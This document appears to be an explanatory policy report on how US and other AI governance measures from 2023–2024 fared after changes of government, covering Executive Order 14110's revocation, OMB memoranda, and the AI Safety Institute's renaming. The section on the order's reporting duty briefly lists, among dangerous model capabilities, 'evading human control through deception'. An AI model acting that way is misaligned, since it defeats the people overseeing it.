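# Do early AI governance measures survive a change of government?

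## What does it mean for an AI measure to survive, and how is each kind undone?

AI governance measures are the laws, executive orders, agency rules, public bodies and agreements with companies that governments use to try to influence how people build and use artificial intelligence. Measures on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, mostly date from 2023 and 2024. In the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers and company executives warned governments that more capable systems might help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, while other groups pressed them about bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed US federal agencies to address nearly all of these concerns. According to *AI tug-of-war*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the order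 placed 150 requirements on more than 50 agencies and other government bodies. Britain and the United States both announced institutes to test frontier models that November. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, South Korea's National Assembly passed an AI Basic Act that December, and Canada's Parliament had an AI bill before it throughout this period.

Within two years of Biden's order, the leadership had changed in all four of the countries on this list:

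- Britain: Keir Starmer (Labour) replaced Rishi Sunak (Conservative) on 5 July 2024, after a general election. Andy Burnham, also Labour, replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026 without one.
- United States: Donald Trump (Republican) succeeded Biden (Democrat) on 20 January 2025.
- Canada: Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau, a fellow Liberal, on 14 March 2025.
- South Korea: Lee Jae-myung (Democratic Party) took office on 4 June 2025, two months after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon Suk Yeol (People Power Party).

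Some of these handovers tested the measures harder than others. Carney and Burnham took over from colleagues in their own parties. In Britain, leaders now change far more often than governing parties do, and the country has had seven prime ministers since 2016, according to Lawless (2026) in *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*. The American handover was the hardest test, because Republicans had called Order 14110 "dangerous" in their 2024 platform and Trump had promised to repeal it.

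### Name, function and effect

A measure is durable if it keeps operating after the government that adopted it has left office. Much disagreement about what became of the early measures arises because "keeps operating" can mean three things. A measure survives in name if its text, or the body it set up, still exists. It survives in function if that text or body still does its original work, and in effect if people still behave differently because of it.

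A measure can survive in name after losing its function and its effect, as an invented case shows. A government founds a Model Testing Office, hires thirty engineers and persuades five AI developers to hand over each new model a month before release. Its successor keeps the office, its name and its budget line, but reassigns the engineers to promote AI exports. The developers stop sending their models and, since nobody is waiting for results, drop the month of testing from their schedules.

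A measure can also keep influencing companies after it loses legal force. Order 14110 lost its force in January 2025, but the technical guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written under it stayed available, and lawyers at Baker McKenzie observed that companies widely used such guidance voluntarily as a benchmark. Effect is the hardest of these to establish. A company may keep testing its models because its customers or insurers expect it, so an observer has to work out what the company would have done without the measure.

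### The ways a measure ends

The most direct way to undo a measure is revocation, in which a successor formally cancels it. The successor often then replaces it with a different measure on the same subject. Trump did both to Order 14110 within four days, revoking it on 20 January 2025 and signing his own AI order on 23 January. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, is also a formal act, but it usually undoes another government's measure. A bill can also expire if the legislature doesn't pass it before the term or session ends.

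A measure can also end without any change to its text. Under redirection, a government keeps a body or programme but changes its purpose, priorities or chain of command, as in the invented testing office. A government can also withhold money or staff from a measure, or leave a rule on the books and bring no cases under it. None of this requires a signed, dated document, so anyone who counts surviving measures from statute books and official registers will count too many.

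A successor's choice among these routes depends a good deal on the measure's legal form. American measures differ widely by form in how much work it takes to undo them.

### Orders, memoranda and guidance

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing another, and some orders have gone back and forth for years. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, traces one on the notices that federal contractors must give workers about joining a union. George H. W. Bush issued it in April 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed the younger Bush in January 2009. An adviser to George W. Bush described another order, on budget earmarks, as one "that future presidents have to repeal or live with".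 Congress may also nullify the legal effect of an order that a president issued under powers Congress had delegated, according to the same briefing.

Revoking an order does not by itself cancel what agencies have already done under it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, sorted the products of Order 14110 into finished projects, guidelines, programmes and regulations in its explainer *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, and expected only the finished projects to last without fresh support. The US AI Safety Institute was a different case because the Commerce Department had created it under its own older powers. A successor must take a further step to change or undo all this work. In his replacement order, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted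 with the new policy.

Presidents also give instructions by memorandum, which has much the same legal force as an executive order and is just as easy for a later president to withdraw. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issues memoranda too, and its director can replace them. Trump gave the director 60 days to revise the Biden-era memorandum on how agencies may use AI.

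Presidents control agency guidance a little less directly. Guidance sets out how an agency interprets the law or what it recommends, and the agency can generally change it without consulting the public. On the first day in office, a new president can tell agency heads to withdraw it, according to a 2016 note from congressional researchers quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*. The agencies then have to find each document and decide what to do with it.

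### Rules, and the duty to give reasons

Binding regulations are the first of these instruments that a new administration cannot cancel with a signature alone. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency making a regulation must normally publish a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, let anyone comment, consider the comments, and publish a final text at least 30 days before it takes effect. Brookings' *What will deregulation look like under the second Trump administration* estimates that this process, called notice and comment, typically takes around a year. The Act defines rulemaking to include amending and repealing a rule, so a new administration has to go through the same steps to repeal a final rule.

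Proposed rules have no such protection, and a new administration can withdraw them at once, as researchers at George Washington University explained in Federal News Network's *How much of Biden's regulatory agenda will survive under Trump?*. Two of the most ambitious regulations to come out of Order 14110 were still proposals when Biden left office. They would have required frontier developers and cloud providers to report to the government.

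Since 1981, incoming administrations have routinely frozen pending rules by ordering agencies to stop sending rules for publication, withdraw those not yet published and consider delaying those not yet in effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Responses to Midnight Rulemaking* (2025) describes how courts have limited these freezes. The federal appeals court in Washington has held that once the Office of the Federal Register has put a rule on public display, usually one business day before publication, the agency must go through notice and comment to rescind it. Courts also treat a long suspension as a repeal in effect. Short delays generally go ahead. In January 2017, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency postponed 30 rules for 60 days without asking for comments, arguing that there was no time to do so.

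Much AI policy falls under the large exceptions to notice and comment. Agencies may skip this process for military and foreign affairs functions, their own management, and grants and contracts. An agency can therefore quickly add safety conditions to its purchases of AI systems, and its next head can remove them just as quickly.

An agency that reverses a rule must properly explain the change as well as follow the required procedure, or courts will strike the change down. The Supreme Court developed this doctrine in three cases. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), it reviewed the Reagan administration's repeal of a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Court held that a repeal must meet the same standard of reasoning as a new rule. The agency had failed to meet it, because it had doubts about the belts but never explained why it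 could not require airbags alone. Justice William Rehnquist wrote separately that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable ground for an agency to reappraise its policies, but he agreed that this agency had not explained its decision on airbags.

*FCC v. Fox* (2009) made the burden lighter. The Federal Communications Commission had begun to penalise isolated swear words on television, which it had previously tolerated. The Court ruled by five votes to four that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one. The agency must show that it knows it is changing course, that the law permits the new policy and that it has good reasons for it. It must explain itself more fully when it contradicts its earlier findings of fact or when people have relied on the old policy.

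In *DHS v. Regents* (2020), a five-justice majority of the Supreme Court set aside the first Trump administration's decision to end a programme that shielded from deportation some 700,000 people who had come to the country as children. Nobody disputed that the government could end the programme, but officials had not considered how people had come to rely on it, or whether to keep the protection from deportation while dropping the benefits attached to it. The programme was still in place when that administration left office. It had begun as a memorandum, without notice and comment, so the duty to give reasons can apply to informal measures too.

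This duty would probably help an AI measure less than it helped the immigrants. It binds agencies but not the president, who can revoke an order without giving reasons. Someone must also sue to enforce it and show a concrete injury. Companies burdened by a safety rule are unlikely to sue to keep it, and the public it protects is dispersed and may struggle to show harm.

A successor can also let the courts strike down a rule. Opponents challenge most major rules, and a new administration may ask judges to put a case on hold while it reconsiders the rule, or may decline to defend it. Revesz (2025), in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*, describes how Biden's agencies prepared for this by finishing priority rules early enough to defend them in court themselves, and by adding clauses to keep the rest of a rule in force if a judge struck down part of it.

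### The Congressional Review Act

Congress has a faster way to remove a recent rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send new rules to Congress, and members then have 60 legislative days to introduce a resolution of disapproval. The resolution needs only a simple majority in each house and the president's signature. It cannot be filibustered in the Senate, where most bills in practice need 60 votes out of 100. If a session ends before the 60 days are up, they start again in the next session. An incoming Congress can therefore overturn rules from the last months of the outgoing administration. In 2025, this covered rules sent to Congress from 16 August 2024. Once a rule is overturned, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless Congress specifically authorises it.

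The president must sign resolutions under the Act, so it is mainly useful to a new president whose party controls both houses, as Trump's did in 2025. He signed 22 resolutions that year, bringing the total since 1996 to 42, including 38 signed by him, according to Ballotpedia (2025). Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, but they would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override Trump's veto and use the Act against his own rules.

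The Act's reach has also grown. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026), 13 of the 22 resolutions followed the usual pattern. The other nine targeted decisions that agencies had never regarded as rules and so had never sent to Congress, including permissions for California to set its own vehicle standards and a 2022 land plan. For the California permissions, Republicans overrode both the Senate's adviser on procedure and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The practice continued into 2026. On 27 April, Trump signed a resolution against a 2023 order that had closed about 225,000 acres of Minnesota forest to mining leases (White House, *Congressional Bill H.J.Res. 140 Signed into Law*, 2026).

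Richard Revesz, who wrote the law review article on Biden's rules and is also credited on this tally, ran the White House office that timed those rules, so his praise for the office's planning deserves some caution. Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, defended the wider use to Brugger (2026), in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*, saying that it keeps agencies answerable to elected lawmakers. Whether or not that use is justified, Congress may now be able to overturn AI guidance from 2023 and 2024 that agencies never sent to it. A hostile president could withdraw such guidance anyway, but a resolution would also ban agencies from reissuing it, even under later, friendlier administrations. Courts have yet to settle how widely that ban applies.

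### Money, statutes and promises

Most federal programmes depend on appropriations, the laws by which Congress grants money, usually for a single year. A programme can end without a decision to end it if Congress leaves its funding out of the next budget. Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on enforcing a particular rule. A president cannot use an executive order to spend money that Congress has not granted.

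A statute is the hardest of the American instruments to remove. Repeal requires passage by both houses, which in practice means 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto. Supporters of an executive measure therefore often try to codify it, or write it into statute. In the last Congress under Biden, members of both parties sponsored bills to codify the AI Safety Institute. A statute may oblige the government to maintain an office, but it protects the office's work less well, because the president still chooses who leads it and Congress still decides each year what it can spend.

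Voluntary agreements are at the other extreme, because neither side needs a legal procedure to withdraw. Biden's officials negotiated commitments on testing, information sharing and watermarking with sixteen leading AI companies, by the count of Americans for Responsible Innovation. A new government can lose interest in such commitments and a company can quietly change its practice, and outsiders may not notice either for a long time.

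### Independent agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Some federal agencies used to have further protection. Congress gave their heads fixed terms and let the president dismiss them only for stated causes such as neglect of duty, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. The standard example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices and, under Biden, brought cases against companies that had deceived consumers about AI products. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms. A new president could name one of them chair on the first day but might wait some time for a majority.

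That protection has largely gone. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him by six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution places all executive power in one president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone exercising it. In the majority's view, the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues in federal court.

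The ruling formally concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the legal status of dozens of similar commissions is now precarious, and that the president can probably remove their members at will. The justices left open whether the ruling applies to specialised courts such as the Tax Court, and did not directly address lower-ranking officers whom agency heads appoint. But in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of a distinct historical tradition, according to the Congressional Research Service. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow and stresses that the administration had not let the governor argue her case.

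A legislator who wants to shield a future AI regulator from the next president thus has fewer tools than before. Congress could still set a quorum for a commission or require more than a bare majority for its decisions, so that at least one member from the minority party must agree. Such requirements would slow a friendly majority as much as a hostile one. The AI Safety Institute never had any of this protection because it was part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president could always dismiss.

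### Parliamentary systems

The ranking of instruments is different in Britain and Canada, where a government normally commands the majority that makes the law. The same majority can repeal a statute without facing a 60-vote hurdle or a presidential veto. Britain's unelected House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but cannot block them indefinitely. An Act of Parliament is therefore less secure than an act of Congress, at least against a determined new government with a solid majority. Unfinished bills are weaker still. They die when Parliament is dissolved for an election, and generally when a session ends, unless members vote to carry them over or revive them. Canada's AI bill died this way in January 2025. South Korea differs from both countries because it elects its president and its National Assembly separately, so a new president may face a hostile legislature or inherit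 a friendly one. The European Union also differs, because changing the AI Act takes a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and the member states.

The times below are typical ones and leave out lawsuits, which can add years.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | Typical time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president; Congress, if the order rests on delegated power | One day |
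| White House memorandum | The president, or the OMB director for that office's memoranda | One day to a few months |
| Agency guidance | The agency, often on the president's instruction | Days to months |
| Proposed rule | The agency | Days |
| Final rule, recently issued | Congress by simple majority, with the president's signature | A few months, within a limited window |
| Final rule, older | The agency, through notice and comment and with reasons | About a year |
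| Appropriation | Congress, by not renewing it | Up to a year |
| US statute | Congress, in practice with 60 Senate votes, and the president | Often years, if it happens at all |
| Voluntary agreement | Either side | No minimum |
| Statute in a parliamentary system | The governing majority | Months to about a year |

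## What happened to Executive Order 14110 and the work it had ordered?

Executive Order 14110 was as easy to undo as any federal measure, but agencies had carried it out through many of the legal forms described above, from voluntary guidance to proposed regulations. As a result, some of the work stopped as soon as the order was revoked, while other parts were still running under new names in 2026.

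### What Biden ordered

In the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden set out eight principles, including safety and security, civil rights, privacy and American leadership abroad. Most of the text was instructions to named officials, many with deadlines of 90, 180 or 270 days. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely. These had to include a companion on generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The Energy Department had to develop tools for testing whether models could help someone create nuclear, biological or chemical threats. Other instructions dealt with the government's own use of AI, discrimination in housing and hiring, and researchers' access to computing power.

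Nearly all of these instructions bound only federal agencies. The main exception was a reporting duty for companies developing "dual-use foundation models", roughly what people now call frontier models. Biden defined them as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) that could do well at seriously dangerous tasks. His examples were helping non-experts make biological and other weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. Developers had to tell the government what they planned to train, who held the finished parameters and how they guarded them against theft. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era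 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers). The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster that size would need at least eleven and a half days to train a model to the main threshold.

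Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer training a large model that could be useful in cyberattacks. The providers would also have to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities.

### How much the agencies had finished

The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reports that by the order's first anniversary, agencies had completed every action due in that year, more than a hundred. Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), who produced the count of 150 requirements, had been checking the White House's earlier announcements against public evidence. They could confirm only 11 of the 21 requirements that the White House called complete at 90 days, and 49 of 69 at 180 days (Stanford HAI, *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*). Agencies may still have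 completed the rest, since they did some of the work confidentially and published little about other parts.

Stanford HAI last updated the status of individual requirements in June 2024, so the January 2025 figure relies on the White House's own account. The White House's hundred-odd actions equal at least two-thirds of Stanford's 150 requirements, but agencies may not have finished that share of the work. The White House and Stanford may have split the order into tasks differently, and some requirements had no deadline or were meant to continue indefinitely.

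Completing a task also did not always put a working measure in place. Biden had told Commerce only to propose the cloud regulations, so the White House listed that task as implemented in January 2024, although proposed regulations are not binding. It listed the developers' reporting duty as implemented in the same month, but Stanford's researchers marked it "in progress" because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to report and would need to keep collecting and evaluating their reports.

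### The revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). Some law firms' alerts give the revoking order the wrong number, but Trump used 14148 in a letter to Congress that March, which Congress printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revoking order cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by Trump's count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, and Order 14110 was fifty-ninth on the list. The revoking order's opening statement of purpose criticised diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules, and did not mention AI.

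Trump told the heads of his domestic policy and economic councils to review everything agencies had done under the 78 documents and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. He also froze pending regulations that day. Americans for Responsible Innovation explained that under the freeze, neither unfinished reporting rule could advance until the new administration had reviewed it.

Three days later Trump signed Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order (Federal Register, 2025) assigned the review of AI work to a different group: his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser. They had to look for anything that might obstruct the new policy of sustaining and enhancing American "global AI dominance". If an agency could not cancel such a measure immediately, it had to grant every exemption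 the measure allowed in the meantime. These exemptions could have much of the effect of a repeal before the agency finished the legal procedure. The order identified only two documents by number, the OMB memoranda on federal AI use and purchasing, and called for an AI action plan within 180 days.

Some of Biden's AI policy survived Trump's first week in office. Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), an alert from a Washington law firm, noted that two orders from Biden's last days in office were still in force, one offering federal land for AI data centres and the other dealing with cybersecurity. Trump told reporters that the land order sounded like something he would like, but he revoked it in July 2025, when he signed his own order to speed up permits for data centres. Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI and the AI Safety Institute also outlasted the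 first week.

### The reporting duty for developers

The Commerce Department had been collecting information from AI developers for almost a year when Trump took office. In January 2024 Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said her department was using the Defense Production Act to survey companies each time they trained a new large language model and to obtain their safety data. By October, companies had told the department about their red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters.

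In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, tried to turn this survey into a regulation. Its *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed adding the reporting duty to the bureau's standing rules on industrial surveys, with reports due every quarter. The bureau took comments until 11 October but did not publish a final rule in the 101 days left before the inauguration.

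Developers' duty to report ended with the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposed regulation never became final. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had complained of "onerous regulations" that would hold the United States back while China pressed ahead, and some Republicans in Congress had considered the Defense Production Act the wrong legal basis for the reporting requirement. Even a final rule might have lasted only a few months longer, because the new Congress could have overturned it under the Congressional Review Act.

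Government access to unreleased models returned in 2026 under a new framework. Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had not published it by October.

### The cloud rule

The cloud rule seemed more likely to survive because Trump had started it. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, he ordered Commerce to propose regulations requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Biden's order added the reports on AI training, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two in one proposal on 29 January 2024.

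When Trump revoked Biden's order, he left his own 2021 order in place. Both orders relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that Barack Obama had declared in 2015, and Trump told Congress in a March 2025 letter that the emergency remained in effect. Commerce could therefore have dropped the AI reports and finished the rule on identity checks, but the 2021 order alone could not make officials finish it. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as proposed and not enacted.

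In November 2026 Commerce did regulate foreigners' remote use of American chips, but by a different method. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from evading chip export controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The 2024 proposal would have covered foreign customers from any country, and would have given the government information without requiring a licence. The new rule was an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before it considers comments, and it took effect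 on 19 November, the day it was published, when the 2024 proposal was nearly three years old.

### The memoranda on federal AI use

OMB's memorandum M-24-10, issued in March 2024, set conditions for agencies' own use of AI, and M-24-18, issued that October, covered their purchases of it. Both stayed in force when Trump revoked the order that had called for them. On 3 April 2025, about ten days after the deadline Trump had set, OMB replaced them with M-25-21 on use and M-25-22 on purchases.

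Americans for Responsible Innovation had expected trouble for the first memorandum because it restricted "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, language the new administration disliked. OMB removed the two labels but kept most of the safeguards attached to them, as a comparison of the two texts on AI use shows.

| Subject | M-24-10 (Biden, March 2024) | M-25-21 (Trump, April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
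| Systems that need safeguards | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI, defined largely by effects on rights, safety and access to services |
| Before use | Impact assessment, real-world testing, independent evaluation | Impact assessment that includes an independent review, and testing before deployment |
| During use | Monitoring, staff training, human oversight | Monitoring, staff training, human oversight |
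| Discrimination | Separate duties to assess fairness and reduce discrimination | Civil rights form part of the impact assessment; no separate duty |
| People affected by a decision | Notice of harmful decisions, human review, and a chance to opt out where practicable | Human review and appeal where appropriate; no separate duty of notice and no opt-out |
| Exceptions | Waivers from the agency's chief AI officer | Waivers from the agency's chief AI officer |
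| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | April 2026 |

The two definitions overlap heavily. Both depend on whether an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious consequences, such as one about someone's benefits, job or medical care. OMB removed mostly the language about equity and some of the individual's entitlements. A person wrongly denied a benefit because of an algorithm can still expect some way to appeal, but may find it harder to learn that an algorithm was involved.

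The requirement that agencies meet the old safeguards or stop using the systems concerned had been in force for only seven weeks when Trump took office. OMB later set a new deadline a year away, which gave agencies that had not complied sixteen months more than the original deadline had allowed.

The purchasing memorandum changed in much the same way. M-25-22 kept provisions against dependence on a single supplier and limits on suppliers' use of government data to train their models. It added a preference for AI products made in the United States.

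M-24-10 had also required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, and M-25-21 kept the post. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) reports that, in October 2024, 94 percent of the largest agencies had publicly named an officer and 86 percent had filed a plan for complying with the memorandum or a statement that they did not use AI. Under an earlier order from Trump's first term, only 12 percent of the agencies concerned had published the required plans. But 89 percent of the named officers already held another senior post, such as chief information officer. Most agencies did not ask Congress for specific funding for these offices, and those that did requested an average of $270,000, excluding the much larger Defense Department. Of the 42 agencies whose compliance plans the researchers examined, 14 described safeguards and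 oversight for generative AI and nine explained how they worked. The post was therefore cheap to keep, and its survival is weak evidence of how carefully agencies check their systems.

Agencies must also still publish an annual inventory of their uses of AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) bases this duty on a statute, the Advancing American AI Act, as well as on M-25-21 and an order Trump signed in December 2020. The inventory predates Biden's order and did not depend on it. Agencies must also report the waivers they grant under M-25-21, so OMB can at least see how often they exempt themselves.

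### The research resource and the published guidance

The National AI Research Resource pilot gives academic researchers computing power, data and models that few universities could afford. The National Science Foundation launched it in January 2024 on Biden's instruction, and by October it had supported more than 150 research teams in 34 states. In January 2025 it was unclear whether the pilot would continue. According to FedScoop's *Trump orders review of Biden admin’s AI work*, a foundation spokesperson said only that the agency was reviewing the new orders, and the White House did not reply. Americans for Responsible Innovation thought existing projects might run until the pilot's planned end in January 2026, with no new ones added.

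The pilot fared better. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a lean, lasting version of the resource, and on 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to write it into statute (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, argued that without shared resources, advanced research might happen only behind closed doors at large companies. The bill is still some way from becoming law. Obernolte had also included the resource in a broader draft with the Democrat Lori Trahan that would preempt many state AI laws, a far more contested subject.

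In July 2024, NIST had finished the Generative AI Profile, a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. The profile lists risks such as false statements, privacy breaches and help with weapons, and suggests ways to manage them. It remained in place after the order was revoked, but the Action Plan told NIST to revise the framework and delete its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

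Guidance on workers and civil rights fared worse. Under Biden's order, the Labor Department had published principles for using AI at work and two documents on how employers and federal contractors could use it lawfully. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against job discrimination, had published material for job seekers. Other officials had explained how housing law applied to automated tenant screening.

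Most of the damage to this guidance came from decisions that had little to do with AI. On 21 January 2025 Trump revoked a 1965 order against discrimination by federal contractors, on which Labor had based its advice to contractors about AI and equal employment. The commission took its AI guidance off its website later that month. In April Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a practice harms one group more than another and intent does not have to be proved. Complaints about biased algorithms often take this form. The statutes still prohibit discrimination, so employers and landlords remain liable for it in court, but they have less federal advice and face less federal enforcement.

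Revoking Order 14110 did not affect two health regulations from the same period, because both were final rules based on health statutes. One required makers of certified health software to disclose information about their predictive algorithms, and the other required health providers to look for discrimination in the tools they use to make decisions about care.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Legal form | State in January 2025 | Fate by December 2026 |
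|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | Executive order | In force | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| Developers' reports on large models and clusters | Survey under the Defense Production Act | Operating since January 2024 | Ended with the order |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposed rule, September 2024 | Comments closed, no final text | Never final |
| Cloud-customer rule | Proposed rule, January 2024 | Comments closed, no final text | Never final; a narrower rule on remote chip access took effect in November 2026 |
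| Federal AI use (M-24-10) | OMB memorandum | In force | Replaced April 2025; most safeguards kept |
| Federal AI purchases (M-24-18) | OMB memorandum | In force | Replaced April 2025; several protections kept |
| Chief AI officers | Post required by OMB memorandum | In place at nearly all large agencies | Kept under M-25-21 |
| National AI Research Resource | Pilot programme | Operating, future unclear | Endorsed by Trump's Action Plan; House committee voted 29–0 to codify it |
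| Generative AI Profile | Voluntary guidance | Published | Outlasted the order; White House told NIST to revise its parent framework |
| Guidance on workers and civil rights | Agency guidance | Published | Partly withdrawn; advice to contractors lost its legal basis |

### Whether there was much left to revoke

On the day of the revocation, some observers thought it would change little. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, said that agencies had written their reports and anyone could build on them. "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded," she argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*. She added that much of the order had continued themes from Trump's first term.

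Givens was right about the reports, and the inventory's survival supports her second point. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, likewise told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that finished work would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced it. But the IAPP pointed out that rulemaking and companies' test reports had stopped that day. These were only a few of the order's 150 tasks, but the test reports were the main duty it had placed on private companies, and the two proposed rules would have been its main lasting regulations of them.

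Agencies had met the order's first deadlines, but some of the work was meant to recur. Biden had told agencies to reassess the risks of AI in power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure at least once a year, and told Commerce to keep the reporting thresholds up to date. A threshold or risk assessment from 2024 is of limited use for 2026 models.

It is harder to judge how much the developers' reports achieved before they ended. Companies sent them confidentially for less than a year, and Commerce did not disclose who had reported or whether it had acted on any report. Some developers had already made voluntary commitments to Biden, so they might have done much of the same testing anyway. The government lost a legal right to see the results, but nobody outside it can tell whether that right had changed how any company built or released a model.

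## What became of the US AI Safety Institute?

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute to help carry out Executive Order 14110, and the institute outlasted the order. By late 2026 it had its third name and was still working on tests of frontier models, but it had no permanent director and had largely stopped publishing its results.

### An office inside NIST

Commerce announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order. It put the institute inside NIST, its standards agency, to support the duties Biden had given the department, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). NIST (2023) also described the institute as part of its response to the order. A reader of these announcements could reasonably have expected the institute to close if the order was revoked.

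Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order on AI cancelled the tasks in the order but did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute, because Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had used her department's own powers to create it in an agency she already oversaw.

Congress included $10 million to set up the institute in a spending law for 2024, according to Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. In October 2024, Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI told the institute to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, write guidance on safety testing for developers and report its findings to the president's national security adviser. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* lists these duties and notes that Congress had never formally authorised the institute. A new commerce secretary could therefore reshape it without legislation.

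In early 2025 the institute looked vulnerable. Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) reported that its staff were bracing for firings that February, amid wider cuts at science agencies. That month, however, the institute announced a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests of AI systems. Four months later, the new administration decided to keep the institute.

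### The new mission of June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). This criticism was odd because the institute had no power to regulate anyone. In the next sentence of his statement, Lutnick promised to keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". The next day, Carvao (2025) called the language somewhat contradictory.

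The list of tasks that followed was more precise. The table compares it with the mission that Commerce had announced in 2023.

| Subject | November 2023 | June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Evaluate them for safety and emerging risks | Evaluate them for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons | Kept, but narrower |
| Standards and guidance | Safety, security and testing | Mainly security; help industry write voluntary standards | Kept, but narrower |
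| Other federal agencies | General coordination | Joint work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Kept and made more specific |
| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | Not listed | Dropped |
| Discrimination and privacy | Reduce algorithmic discrimination; support privacy-preserving AI | Not listed | Dropped |
| Outside researchers | Provide places for them to test AI | Collaborative research with industry | Mostly dropped |
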